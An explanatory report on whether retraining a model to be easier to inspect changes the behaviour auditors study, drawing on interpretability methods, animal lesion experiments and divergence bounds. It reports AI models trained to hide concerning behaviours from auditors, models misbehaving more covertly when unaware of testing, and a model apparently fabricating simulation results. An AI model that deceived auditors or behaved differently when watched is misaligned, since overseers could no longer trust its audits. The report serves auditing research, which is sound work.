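# Does Training a Model to Be Easier to Inspect Change the Behavior Being Audited?

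## What auditors want to know and how training can make a model easier to inspect

Training for interpretability means training or retraining an AI model so that people can more easily work out how it produces its outputs. This appeals to auditors because a neural network's behavior depends on millions or billions of numerical weights set during training, which nobody can read like ordinary program code. But retraining changes those weights, so the new model may behave differently from the old one or reach the same answers in a different way. In either case, an auditor who inspects the new model learns less about the old one than it seems.

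In this report, the original model is the one whose behavior the overseers want to audit, as it was before any training for interpretability. The modified model is what a developer gets by retraining the original, or training a new model in its place, to be easier to inspect. The audited behavior is the conduct at issue, such as flattering users or relying on a forbidden feature.

### What an audit tries to establish

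In the broad sense, an audit covers a whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as work in which outsiders with access to non-public information verify the safety and security claims of the developers of the most capable models, and evaluate those developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. But in September 2026, Krywko found in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard for a rigorous audit exists.

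Training for interpretability mostly affects one part of auditors' work, the search for hidden or unintended behaviors in a model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) call this alignment auditing in *AuditBench*. To test methods for it, they built 56 language models, training each to have one of 14 concerning behaviors and then not to confess it when asked. Some of these behaviors, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation and are easy to catch, while others, such as a secret loyalty to some country, may show up only when a related subject is raised.

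Auditors can send a model inputs and study its outputs (black-box methods), or they can examine and alter its internal computations (white-box methods). One argument for looking inside is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed passages about being in a test from the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3, and the rate of covert misbehavior rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Written reasoning does not always reveal this awareness. Anthropic's analysis of its Claude Mythos Preview model found signs of unspoken test awareness in the model's internals 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words.

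Looking inside an ordinary model does not guarantee a better audit, though. In the experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI investigator with only a chat interface identified the hidden behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which raised that to 58.0%, was a black-box tool that used a second model to write many varied texts for the target to continue. White-box tools helped on some models but made little difference or even made the audit worse on others. Possible responses are to build better tools or to change the model so that the tools work better on it.

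### Probes, ablation, attributions and circuits

As a model processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from those numbers. A deception probe, for instance, learns from examples to sort activations into honest and deceptive. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained several deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model, and tested them on cases unlike the training examples, such as a model concealing insider trading. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, was best at separating deceptive responses from unrelated text.

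*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an accurate probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher has to interfere with the model. One way is ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of the model or its input to see what changes. Anthropic did something like this when it suppressed internal representations of being under evaluation in two of its models. Apollo Research notes that certain forms of misbehavior then increased somewhat.

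An attribution is a score for how much each input feature contributed to an output. One way to calculate it is by ablation. If ℓ(x) is the score that a model gives to some output on input x, then the attribution of feature i is

α_i = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without i).

If a classifier of film reviews gives the label "negative" a score of 3.0, and the score drops to 0.5 when a researcher hides the word "dull", then the attribution of "dull" is the difference, 2.5.

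A circuit is the small set of components and connections that carries out one task inside a model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 connections that closes quotation marks in Python code. An early layer detects the opening quotation mark and whether it is single or double, and a later layer copies that type to the place where the closing mark belongs.

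All of these can be used to build explanations, but an explanation can be persuasive and wrong. An explanation is faithful if it correctly predicts how a specified model responds to specified interventions. Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs require the change in score that an attribution predicts to be within a set tolerance of the change a researcher observes after making the intervention. They also require that training has prepared the model for that kind of intervention. Otherwise, hiding the word in the film review gives the model an input unlike any it was trained on (out-of-distribution), and the drop of 2.5 may partly result from the unfamiliar gap rather than the loss of the word. Much of the case for retraining is based on this problem.

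### Ways of training for easier inspection

The most direct remedy is to train the model on inputs with missing words. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) does this with masked fine-tuning, which leaves half of every training batch untouched. For each example in the other half, it picks a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and hides that share of the words. The model learns its task on both whole and masked inputs, so a researcher can later hide any combination of words without giving the model a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

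Sparsity instead limits the connections inside the model. After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand in their sparsest models. With so few connections, each neuron can take part in only a few computations. The circuits for simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. But sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers doubt that such models will ever match the most capable systems.

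A built-in concept layer forces part of the model's computation through units with human-readable names. In Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, this layer sits just before the output. The score of each possible next word is the sum of contributions from individual concepts, plus a remainder that no concept accounts for. The names come from a library of more than 33,000 concepts that the company drew from millions of documents.

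Self-report training teaches a model to describe its own behavior. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune hundreds of copies of one base model, each with a known behavior, such as adding errors only when someone asks for a spelling correction. They then train a single adapter across the copies so that each copy describes its own behavior when asked. An adapter is a small set of added weights that a developer can switch on or off without changing the original weights. An auditor can then attach the adapter to a model with unknown behavior that was derived from the same base model, and ask it the same questions.

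Rewards taken from a probe only partly belong on this list, because their purpose is to change behavior. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to detect fabricated claims and to assess whether a retraction or correction had addressed them. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for responses that the probes scored highly. The probes took their input from a frozen copy of the starting model, not the model being trained. The method still matters to auditors because it optimizes a model against the kind of internal signal that they might want to rely on later.

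### Did the behavior change, and does the explanation transfer?

Training a model to be easier to inspect raises two separate questions. The behavior question is whether the audited behavior changed, for example whether the modified model flatters users, or relies on the forbidden feature, as much as the original did. The transfer question is whether an explanation obtained from the modified model also holds for the original. Answering one does not answer the other. The modified model may flatter users exactly as often as before but use different components to do so, or it may flatter them less often but produce the remaining flattery in the same way as the original.

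Researchers who study attributions faced the transfer question early. To avoid testing a model on inputs with gaps it had not seen in training, some of them removed the supposedly important words from the training data, retrained the model and measured how much worse it did. Madsen and colleagues, in their work on masking, object that this measures a different model, so the test cannot support conclusions about the deployed one. A network can learn another way to do the task during retraining, much as an animal's brain may adapt after a permanent lesion but not during a brief silencing. Two models with indistinguishable accuracy can also give contradictory attributions for the same input, and even models with identical outputs can use different mechanisms, so good performance does not show that findings about one model apply to the other.

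The transfer question can arise without any training for interpretability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports most evaluations on the finished model, but its white-box analysis used activations from an early snapshot taken before training ended. In one transcript, a tool that translates activations into English suggested that the model had made up the results of a simulation it never ran. This is useful evidence about the snapshot, but separate evidence is needed to show that the finished model has the same internal states in the same situation. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions are no longer met.

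### Three uses of a modified model

How much either question matters depends on what the developer does with the modified model.

The developer may deploy the retrained model in place of the original. Its explanations then need to be faithful only to itself. Masked fine-tuning suits this use best, because the model being tested is the one in service. Overseers still have to check how the new model behaves, and they cannot carry over what they learned about the old one.

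Alternatively, the original model can stay in service while researchers study the modified model as a stand-in. In preliminary experiments, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with layers that translate between the two models' activations, so that people can read the sparse model to understand the ordinary one. This is the realistic option when the modified model is too inefficient to deploy. But an explanation that is perfectly faithful to the stand-in may be worthless to the auditor if it does not also hold for the original.

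A switchable part, such as an introspection adapter, leaves the original weights unchanged. Switching it off restores the original model exactly, so the behavior users see doesn't change. With the part on, however, the auditor is examining the original and added weights together, and the combined model's self-reports may not be true of the original alone. Because the original is still available, the auditor can test those reports against it.

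### A loan classifier before and after retraining

Suppose a lender uses a classifier to approve or refuse loans, and a regulator wants to know whether the classifier relies on postcode, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. The lender retrains the classifier to be explainable. The original classifier approved everyone from the northern postcode, while the retrained one approves everyone with a high income. The two compare as follows on 1,000 test applicants.

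| Postcode | Income | Applicants | Would repay | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | High | 450 | 450 | Approves | Approves |
| North | Low | 50 | 25 | Approves | Refuses |
| South | High | 50 | 25 | Refuses | Approves |
| South | Low | 450 | 0 | Refuses | Refuses |

Each model makes the right decision on 950 of the 1,000 applicants, an accuracy of 95%. The original always reverses its decision when an auditor changes only the postcode, and the modified model always does so when the auditor changes only the income. Neither reverses its decision in the other test. "Income decides" is therefore a faithful explanation of the modified model. It also matches the original's decisions on 900 applicants, so it could look convincing for that model too, but in every postcode test it wrongly predicts that the original's decision will stay the same.

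If the lender replaces the original model with the modified one, an auditor of the modified model correctly concludes that lending now depends on income. An auditor who had examined only the original would report that lending depends on postcode, which was true until the switch but is now out of date. That finding still matters to the 50 high-income applicants from the south whom the lender refused using the original model. An explanation of the new model is not evidence that the lender treated them properly.

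If the original model stays in service and the modified model is only a stand-in, the same explanation is misleading. An auditor who inspects the modified model concludes that the lender doesn't use postcode, while the deployed classifier still uses it for every applicant. Comparing the models' accuracy doesn't reveal the difference, because they are equally accurate. An auditor who inspects the original gets the correct answer with only the postcode test.

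Finally, suppose that the lender leaves the original weights alone and attaches an adapter that makes the classifier state its reasons, and that the adapter has the same side effect as the retraining. The classifier then decides by income and gives income as its reason when the adapter is on, but decides by postcode when it is off. If the auditor tests only with the adapter on, the findings will apply to customers only if the lender also keeps it on for them. Running all 1,000 applications in both settings would reveal 100 changed decisions, showing that the adapter does more than add an explanation. But if the test set contained only the 900 people whose income and postcode point to the same decision, the two settings would agree on everyone, and the auditor would have to change the postcodes to see any difference.

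## Silencing and lesion experiments in animals

Neuroscientists have two main ways to test whether an animal needs a brain area for some behavior. They can silence the area for seconds or hours with light or a drug, or they can destroy it, which is called a lesion, and test the animal after surgery. Silencing is an acute intervention, a change made while the system is running, with no time for it to adapt. A lesion is a chronic intervention, a lasting change to which the brain does adapt. One form of adaptation is compensation, in which other parts take over the work of the missing one. The two methods can give opposite results for the same area. An auditor can get similarly conflicting results by switching off part of a network in one test and retraining the network without that part in another.

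### A skill that survives a lesion but not silencing

In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) taught rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. The rats needed 10,000 to 15,000 attempts to learn this, according to Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015). Each rat found its own way to fill the time between presses, such as scratching the wall, and then repeated those movements almost exactly. The researchers then destroyed the motor cortex, which most neuroscientists believed controlled learned skills like this one. On their first day back at the lever, the rats repeated their individual routines. Ölveczky (2015), whose laboratory ran the experiment, reports in the slides for his talk *neural circuits underlying motor skill learning and execution* that after a ten-day break, the lesions significantly affected only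 one of 11 rats.

Another 11 rats that lost their motor cortex before training never mastered the task, even after months of practice. The team concluded that the motor cortex helps deeper brain areas learn the skill, which they can then perform without it. This applies only to movements that need little dexterity. In a dissertation, *The role of motor cortex in the acquisition and production* (2014), Kawai reported that lesions did impair rats that had learned to make spatially precise movements with a joystick.

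Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, used the same lever task but silenced the motor cortex instead of destroying it. They injected five trained rats with muscimol, a drug that temporarily stops neurons from firing, on the side of the brain that controls the preferred paw. The test began an hour and a half later and lasted only ten minutes, which gave the rats little opportunity to adjust. Their success rate dropped sharply and their paw movements lost their usual form, even though the drug acted on a much smaller volume of brain than the earlier lesions had removed. Two of the rats also received larger injections, after which they managed only a few single presses and earned no rewards. In another five rats, stimulating the motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill, even though the stimulation was too weak to make a resting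 rat move.

The team noticed the discrepancy by chance. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (2015), Ölveczky accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy that part completely. Ten days later, the rat could still press the lever correctly, without having practiced since. Someone who had only silenced the motor cortex would have concluded that the rats needed it for this skill, the opposite of what the lesions suggested.

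### How silencing one area disturbs another

Otchy and colleagues suspected that sudden silencing also disrupts other areas that receive signals from the silenced one. They couldn't check this in rats because nobody had yet worked out which deeper circuits produce the lever routine, but researchers know the song circuit of zebra finches well. A male finch learns one courtship song, and an area called HVC is thought to generate its timing. HVC receives excitatory signals from a smaller area, Nif.

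When the team destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five finches, the birds began singing again two days later, with songs close to their originals. Five other finches received muscimol in Nif and sang within about 20 minutes, but their song was unstructured and resembled the babbling of young birds, or of adults that have lost HVC. To rule out a leak of the drug into HVC, the researchers injected the same dose slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, and the song did not change.

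They then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side with an electric current. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on that side, HVC activity dropped immediately and came back over the following hours. The birds resumed singing after a little over an hour, and some of their early songs were badly degraded. The songs were back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of HVC activity during singing was back to normal by the third. So a lesion causes the same kind of disturbance as silencing, but it passes before most researchers would see it, because finches usually don't sing for a day or two after surgery.

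The proposed mechanism is homeostatic regulation, in which neurons adjust their own excitability to restore their usual level of activity. Otchy and colleagues modeled HVC as a chain of neurons in which each link activates the next. Without input from Nif, many model neurons no longer reached the threshold for firing, so the activity slowed down or died out partway along the chain. Once the thresholds could adapt, the chain worked again. As the model predicted, real birds sang more slowly and broke off more often just after a lesion. The researchers could not exclude other mechanisms. For the rats, the evidence of a disturbance elsewhere in the brain is only indirect.

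### Instructive and permissive areas

To describe these results, Otchy and colleagues distinguish two roles a brain area can have in a behavior. An instructive area contributes essential information or computation that the rest of the system can't get elsewhere. A permissive area contributes neither, but the behavior fails if the area's activity suddenly stops. On their account, Nif is permissive for an adult finch's song, and so is the motor cortex for the lever routine. The same area can be instructive for something else, as the motor cortex seems to be when a rat first learns the routine.

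Silencing an area can't show whether its role is instructive or only permissive, because the behavior is disrupted either way. Recovery after a lesion seems to be better evidence that the area was only permissive, but Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) point out in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* that other circuits could take over the role of an instructive area. So when silencing disrupts a behavior that recovers after a lesion, either silencing made the area seem too important by disturbing its neighbors, or the lesion made it seem too unimportant because the brain compensated.

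For the lever routine and the finch song, the first explanation is more convincing. The animals had no chance to practice between the lesion and the test, and each animal's own pattern came back. A rat that had to relearn the task with other brain areas would probably have settled on a new routine.

The evidence from mouse whiskers is harder to interpret. Hong, Lacefield and colleagues (2018), in *Sensation, movement and learning in the absence of barrel cortex*, trained mice to feel for a pole with a single whisker and release a lever when they touched it. In ten mice, the researchers used light to silence barrel cortex, the area that processes touch from the whiskers. This blocked about 95% of the firing of its excitatory cells, and performance fell but stayed above chance. In another 11 mice, they removed the barrel cortex that serves the whisker. These mice also did worse a day later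 but recovered completely by their second session. They still depended on touch, since their performance fell to chance when the whisker was trimmed.

The mice took about as long to recover as the finches, but possibly for a different reason. Hong and colleagues also gave eight mice three days of rest after the lesion before testing them again. If the remaining areas had simply recalibrated with time, these mice should have performed well straight away. Instead, they were impaired in their first session and recovered only after returning to the task, which suggests learning. But the mice tested a day after surgery jumped from poor to normal performance between the first session and the second, without the gradual improvement within a session that one would expect of an animal learning a task afresh. Hong and colleagues left both explanations open. Mice with additional damage to the striatum,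 a structure deeper in the brain, did not recover, so the striatum may be the area that supports the task without barrel cortex.

### Why neither method is right by default

Lesions can understate a brain area's role, even though the finch results suggest that they give the true answer once the animal has had time to settle. *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* (2015) describes how Wurtz and Goldberg destroyed parts of the superior colliculus in monkeys. Neurons there fire before the eyes jump to a new target, yet the lesions mainly delayed those jumps slightly. Researchers reassessed the area's role only after Hikosaka and Wurtz silenced it with muscimol.

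The two methods sometimes have opposite effects. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) compares studies of the frontal eye fields, which help control eye movements. Patients with permanent damage there were worse at suppressing eye movements, but temporarily disrupting the same area with magnetic pulses made suppression stronger. Magnetic pulses may work differently from true silencing, so adaptation to the permanent damage may not be the only reason for the difference.

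Both methods also have practical faults. Slonina and colleagues note that a lesion can cut nerve fibers that only pass through the area, and can cause connected areas to degenerate. Either effect would make the missing area look more important than it was. Silencing can spread beyond the target area or leave some neurons in it active, and other areas may respond to the leftover activity as if it were a normal signal. Fast silencing also doesn't always prevent the brain from changing. In *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* (2021), researchers silenced the motor cortex of monkeys with muscimol. Neurons in the premotor cortex on both sides of the brain changed their activity as soon as the animals began to have trouble moving.

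In *Experimental mismatch in neural circuits*, a commentary on the finch and rat results, Südhof (2015) concluded that they raise new questions about how best to analyze such circuits. Wolff and Ölveczky (2018) note in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations* that experiments of this kind are difficult to interpret when many parts of a network share a function. Silencing an area comes closer to testing whether the intact brain normally uses it, although this method can produce false positives. Testing an animal long after a lesion shows what it can do without the area, which may reveal little about how it did the task before.

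### Silencing the mouse visual cortex in three stages

Researchers can combine the strengths of the two methods by silencing an area long enough for the animal to recover, and then ceasing to silence it. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, did this with the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice. The mice learned to lick a spout when a striped patch appeared on a screen. The researchers varied the patch's contrast to calculate each mouse's detection threshold, which is lower when the mouse can see fainter patches.

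The usual methods had produced conflicting results. Seven mice with V1 removed on one side did much worse the next day, then recovered substantially but not completely over the next week or so. The researchers couldn't tell whether losing V1 caused the remaining deficit, because the lesions had also killed many neurons in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes. In ten other mice, briefly silencing V1 severely impaired detection, as expected if the mice relied on V1.

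The main experiment used 13 mice whose V1 neurons the researchers could silence directly with blue light.

1. For six sessions, the light was on during a third of the trials, mixed in with normal ones. Detection was much worse on the silenced trials.
2. For the next six sessions, the light stayed on throughout, for about an hour each day. The mice recovered even though V1 remained suppressed. Between sessions the light was off, so V1 worked normally for the rest of the day.
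3. The researchers then went back to silencing V1 on a third of the trials. The original deficit returned on the first day, and by the fourth session it was about as large as at the end of the first stage.

The mice moved from one stage to the next in sessions split between two kinds of silencing. It is unclear how quickly they recovered in the second stage. According to the paper's text, they recovered on the first full day of persistent silencing, but the p-values in a figure legend imply that they were still significantly worse that day than they had been without silencing. By the sixth day, their threshold was not significantly different from that on normal trials in the next stage, although a comparison of 11 mice could miss a moderate difference.

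The first two stages fit at least three explanations, and only the third stage separates the last of these from the others:

| Explanation | Brief silencing | Persistent silencing | Brief silencing again |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 is permissive, and the areas that do the work recalibrate | Deficit | Recovery | No deficit |
| V1 is instructive, but the mice permanently relearn the task with other areas | Deficit | Recovery | No deficit |
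| V1 is the default source of information, and the mice use another source only while V1 is unavailable | Deficit | Recovery | Deficit |
| What the mice did | Deficit | Recovery | Deficit |

Losing V1 on an occasional trial still mattered, which it should not have if other areas had recalibrated to work without V1 or had permanently learned to do the task. Quintana and colleagues therefore conclude that V1 is the default source of information for this task. The mice could use another source when V1 was gone for an entire session, but they went back to V1 once it was available again.

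One objection is that other areas might have recalibrated during the second stage and then lost that adjustment once V1 worked again. But V1 also worked normally between the daily sessions of persistent silencing. If the adjustment disappeared that easily, the mice should have started each of those sessions badly and then improved. Instead, they did about as well in the first fifth of a session as at the end of the previous one.

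The recovered mice might have learned to use the V1 activity that was left, since persistent light reduced V1 firing by 76% in recordings from three mice. But mice with no V1 on the relevant side also partly recovered, which makes it less likely that remaining activity fully explains the recovery. Persistent silencing may also affect mice differently than a lesion does. Quintana and colleagues cite a study in which mice could tell tones apart again within hours of losing their auditory cortex, but did not recover during silencing that lasted as long. The design is also more informative when the deficit returns in the third stage than when it doesn't, because good performance at that stage could have meant either that V1 was permissive all along or that the mice had permanently relearned the task.

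### The same song from a changed circuit

An animal can recover a behavior without its brain returning to its earlier state. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023) permanently silenced many of the inhibitory neurons in the HVC of adult zebra finches. They used a virus to make these cells produce a toxin that prevents them from passing signals to other neurons. Earlier researchers had instead blocked inhibitory signals in HVC with chemicals, which disturbed singing for only a few hours before washing out.

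For the first day or two, the song sounded normal. It began to deteriorate between the second and fifth days, and by the tenth it bore no resemblance to the original. Some structure returned after 40 to 50 days, and by about day 70 each treated bird again sang a song very similar to its old one.

Some of the brain activity had also returned to normal by then. The unusually large voltage swings recorded early on in HVC at night became less frequent as the song recovered. But on day 70, HVC neurons still fired much less than those of untreated birds, while neurons in RA, the next area along the song pathway, fired more. Slow oscillations in HVC also remained stronger than normal. Torok and colleagues conclude that the circuit had reorganized into a new state that could still produce the old song.

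This is the most useful of the animal studies for the transfer question. Someone who heard only the songs from before the injection and from day 70 would have no reason to think the brain had changed. Yet a description of HVC and RA activity on day 70 would be wrong for the same bird before the injection. The researchers made the relevant recordings at night, when the birds were silent, because the damaged songs varied too much to align with one another. The recordings show that the circuit changed. They don't show that the bird produced its song by a different sequence of steps, although that is a plausible inference.

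### Deficits that last

Even a very small brain lesion can have lasting effects. In *Columnar Lesions in Barrel Cortex Persistently Degrade Object Location Discrimination Performance*, Ryan, Laughton and colleagues (2022) used a laser to destroy tiny patches of barrel cortex in mice. This area contains a separate cluster of cells, called a barrel, for each large whisker. A typical lesion destroyed the equivalent of one or two barrels, or around 10,000 neurons, centered on the barrel for the one whisker the mouse could still use.

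Some of the mice had learned to judge by touch whether a pole was nearer or farther away. The lesions made them worse at this, and they did not recover over several days of testing. Ryan and colleagues call the deficit permanent, although several days is short compared with the ten weeks that Torok's finches needed to recover. The mice still moved their whiskers normally, and they could switch immediately to reporting accurately whether a pole was there at all. Other mice that had trained on this simpler detection task from the start got only slightly and temporarily worse after similar lesions.

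So Hong's mice recovered from losing far more of the same area because their task was to detect a pole, which other parts of the brain can apparently manage. Locating the pole seems to require information that the rest of the brain can't replace, at least not within days. Hearing shows a similar pattern. According to Slonina and colleagues, animals without a working auditory cortex make mistakes when walking to the source of a sound, but usually still choose the correct side. An area can therefore be essential for one behavior and dispensable for a similar one. An auditor who finds that one behavior survived a change to a network still has to test closely related behaviors separately.

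### How far the comparison with networks goes

A network component can be permissive in much the way Nif is. Suppose a component outputs nearly the same number for every input. It carries almost no information, but the later layers learned to work with that number. If a researcher sets it to zero, those layers receive values that never occurred in training and may produce nonsense. This failure does not prove that the component did something important, just as the finches' ruined song does not prove that Nif stores the song. Hiding a word in the film review example can mislead a researcher for the same reason.

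Compensation has a counterpart in retraining, since a retrained network may do well without a component that the original relied on.

The comparison fails on how adaptation happens. HVC recovered over hours and days without any singing practice, but a network's weights don't change unless someone trains it. Later layers of a language model may partly compensate for a missing component while processing an input, but a frozen model doesn't get better at this over time. For a network, then, the difference between an acute and a chronic intervention is the training that follows, and the developer controls the amount of training and the data used. Hong and colleagues needed a separate group of rested mice to test whether time alone was enough for recovery, but a frozen network doesn't need that control.

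Developers can also make exact copies of a network, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. Kawai and Otchy had to compare different animals, or the same animal at different times. A developer can switch off a component in one copy, remove it from a second copy and retrain that copy, and give a third copy the same extra training with nothing removed. If all three receive the same inputs, the third copy shows which changes come from the extra training alone.

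A model is also easier to restore than a brain. When the researchers turned V1 back on in the third stage, the mice had already been through days of silencing, and the researchers had to infer what that experience had changed. A developer who has saved the original weights can reload them to recover exactly the model that existed before retraining.

The largest difference between these experiments and interpretability training is what the system adapts to. After a lesion, a rat still gets water for the same two lever presses, so recovery means returning to the old behavior. Training for interpretability adds a new demand, such as giving correct answers when words are missing, working with very few connections or describing its own behavior. A model might meet that demand partly by changing behavior that nobody is measuring. The finches' recovery of their old songs while the toxin was still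 active is therefore no reason to expect a model to keep its old behavior when its developer trains it to do something new.

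## What matching outputs can and cannot guarantee

To show that training for interpretability did no harm, a developer may report that the modified model performs the same as the original. "The same" can mean at least four things:

1. The two models have equal accuracy or equal average loss on a test set.
2. They give the same outputs on inputs like those in the test set.
3. They give the same outputs on every possible input.
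4. They produce those outputs by the same mechanism.

Each statement implies the ones above it but not the ones below it. Accuracy and loss are easy to measure, but behavior is fully unchanged only if the two models give the same outputs on every input. An explanation of one model's internals applies to the other only if the relevant parts of the mechanism are also the same.

### Two features that always agree

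The two loan classifiers were equally accurate but disagreed about 100 of 1,000 applicants, so equal accuracy does not imply equal outputs even on the test set.

To see the other gaps, suppose that a chatbot comments on essays and an auditor wants to know what makes it flatter people. Feature a is true if the user wrote the essay, and feature b is true if the user mentions being nervous. In the training and test data, every author is nervous and nobody else is, so a and b always agree. Here are three models that fit these data perfectly:

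| Model | Praises the essay if | Nervous author | Calm author | Nervous non-author | Calm non-author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | a | Praise | Praise | Criticism | Criticism |
| Modified, version 1 | b | Praise | Criticism | Praise | Criticism |
| Modified, version 2 | (a and b) or (a and not b) | Praise | Praise | Criticism | Criticism |

The test data contain only nervous authors and calm non-authors. Version 1 matches the original perfectly on these data, and more data of the same kind would never reveal a difference between the two models. But an auditor who studies version 1 will conclude that nervousness triggers the flattery, and will be wrong about how the original treats every calm author.

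Version 2 matches the original's outputs for all four kinds of user, but it has an internal step, "a and b", that the original lacks. If a researcher switches off that step, nervous authors no longer get praise. The internal difference matters to an auditor who wants to use a probe or an ablation from one model on the other, but not to one who cares only about outputs.

Nobody can run a language model on every possible input, so showing that two models always give the same output requires a proof. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, survey methods that can give such formal guarantees, including ways to compress a model without changing its behavior. They note that scaling these methods remains an important challenge.

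### From equal loss to a bound on behavior

A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. Two models can therefore have the same loss even if they differ on individual questions, because the differences can cancel out in the average. Suppose a test has two yes-or-no questions. Model A gives the correct answer a probability of 90% on the first question and 10% on the second, and model B does the reverse. Both have a loss of (0.105 + 2.303)/2 = 1.204, but they favor opposite answers on each question.

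Equal loss is more informative when both models are close to the lowest possible loss, because both are then close to the true distribution and therefore to each other. But nobody knows exactly what the lowest possible loss is for open-ended text.

It is better to compare the models directly. If P(y) is the probability that the original gives response y to some input, and Q(y) is the probability that the modified model gives it, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

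KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y)/Q(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and swapping P and Q generally changes it. For models A and B it is 1.76 nats on each question. To compare models over many inputs, researchers average the divergence over those inputs.

A small divergence limits how much any behavior can change. Pinsker's inequality states that

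TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P || Q)/2),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of responses. If the divergence is 0.02 nats, for example, no kind of response can become more or less common by over 10 percentage points. This is a real guarantee, but it limits the absolute change, and for a rare behavior the relative change is often what matters.

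### Why a close match can hide a change in rare behavior

Suppose that the original model fabricates a test result in 1 of every 1,000 responses, and the modified model does so in 1 of every 10,000. Among all other responses, the relative frequencies stay the same. The divergence is then

0.001 ln(0.001/0.0001) + 0.999 ln(0.999/0.9999) ≈ 0.0023 − 0.0009 = 0.0014 nats per response.

For a response of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), that averages about 0.000003 nats per token. A tenfold change in the behavior the auditor cares about has almost no effect on the overall comparison.

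At a divergence of 0.0014 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows a behavior's frequency to change by up to 2.6 percentage points. That limit is tight for something the original model does half the time, but it doesn't help much with rare behaviors. One with a frequency of 0.1% could disappear or rise to 2.7%. An exact calculation narrows the range, but a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 3.7 in 1,000 would still produce the same divergence as the fall to 1 in 10,000. The auditor can't tell from the divergence alone whether fabrication became ten times rarer or nearly four times more common.

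The order of the models in the KL divergence also matters. If the modified model never fabricates results, KL(original || modified) is infinite, but KL(modified || original) is only 0.001 nats. A researcher who estimates either divergence from sampled responses can miss the change if none of the samples contains a fabrication.

Counting a rare behavior directly takes many responses. The chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 behavior at least once in n independent responses is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 responses. Reaching 95% for a 1-in-10,000 behavior takes about 30,000. An auditor who samples 3,000 responses from each model might well find three fabrications in the original and none in the modified model. This result is weak evidence of any change, because if the two models fabricated equally often, three fabrications would all come from the original one time in eight.

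Averaging over inputs can hide even more. If the modified model responds completely differently to one prompt in 100,000, with a divergence of 10 nats on that prompt, the average rises by only 0.0001 nats. Prompts missing from the test set contribute nothing, so a secret loyalty to some country could appear or vanish during retraining without affecting the average if the test prompts never mention that country. Auditors can avoid this by sampling heavily from prompts likely to trigger the behavior, if they can guess which ones those are.

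### Many models fit the same data

The essay example is a case of underspecification: the training data and objective don't determine which of many equally good models training will produce. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) treated this as a problem for the credibility of the whole field. An older name, which Vidal and Ferry credit to Breiman in 2001, is the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

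Vidal and Ferry also argue that if many models predict equally well, a developer can choose one that is easier to understand without losing accuracy. This is a good reason to deploy an interpretable model but a poor reason to use it to explain another model, because the argument depends on the fact that equally accurate models can work differently.

Matching outputs partly constrain a model's internals. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study the last activations before a model computes its output probabilities. If two models give exactly the same probabilities on every input, and their final activations vary enough to meet a technical condition, then one model's final activations are a linear transformation of the other's. An auditor who knew the transformation could convert a linear probe for one model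 into an equivalent probe for the other.

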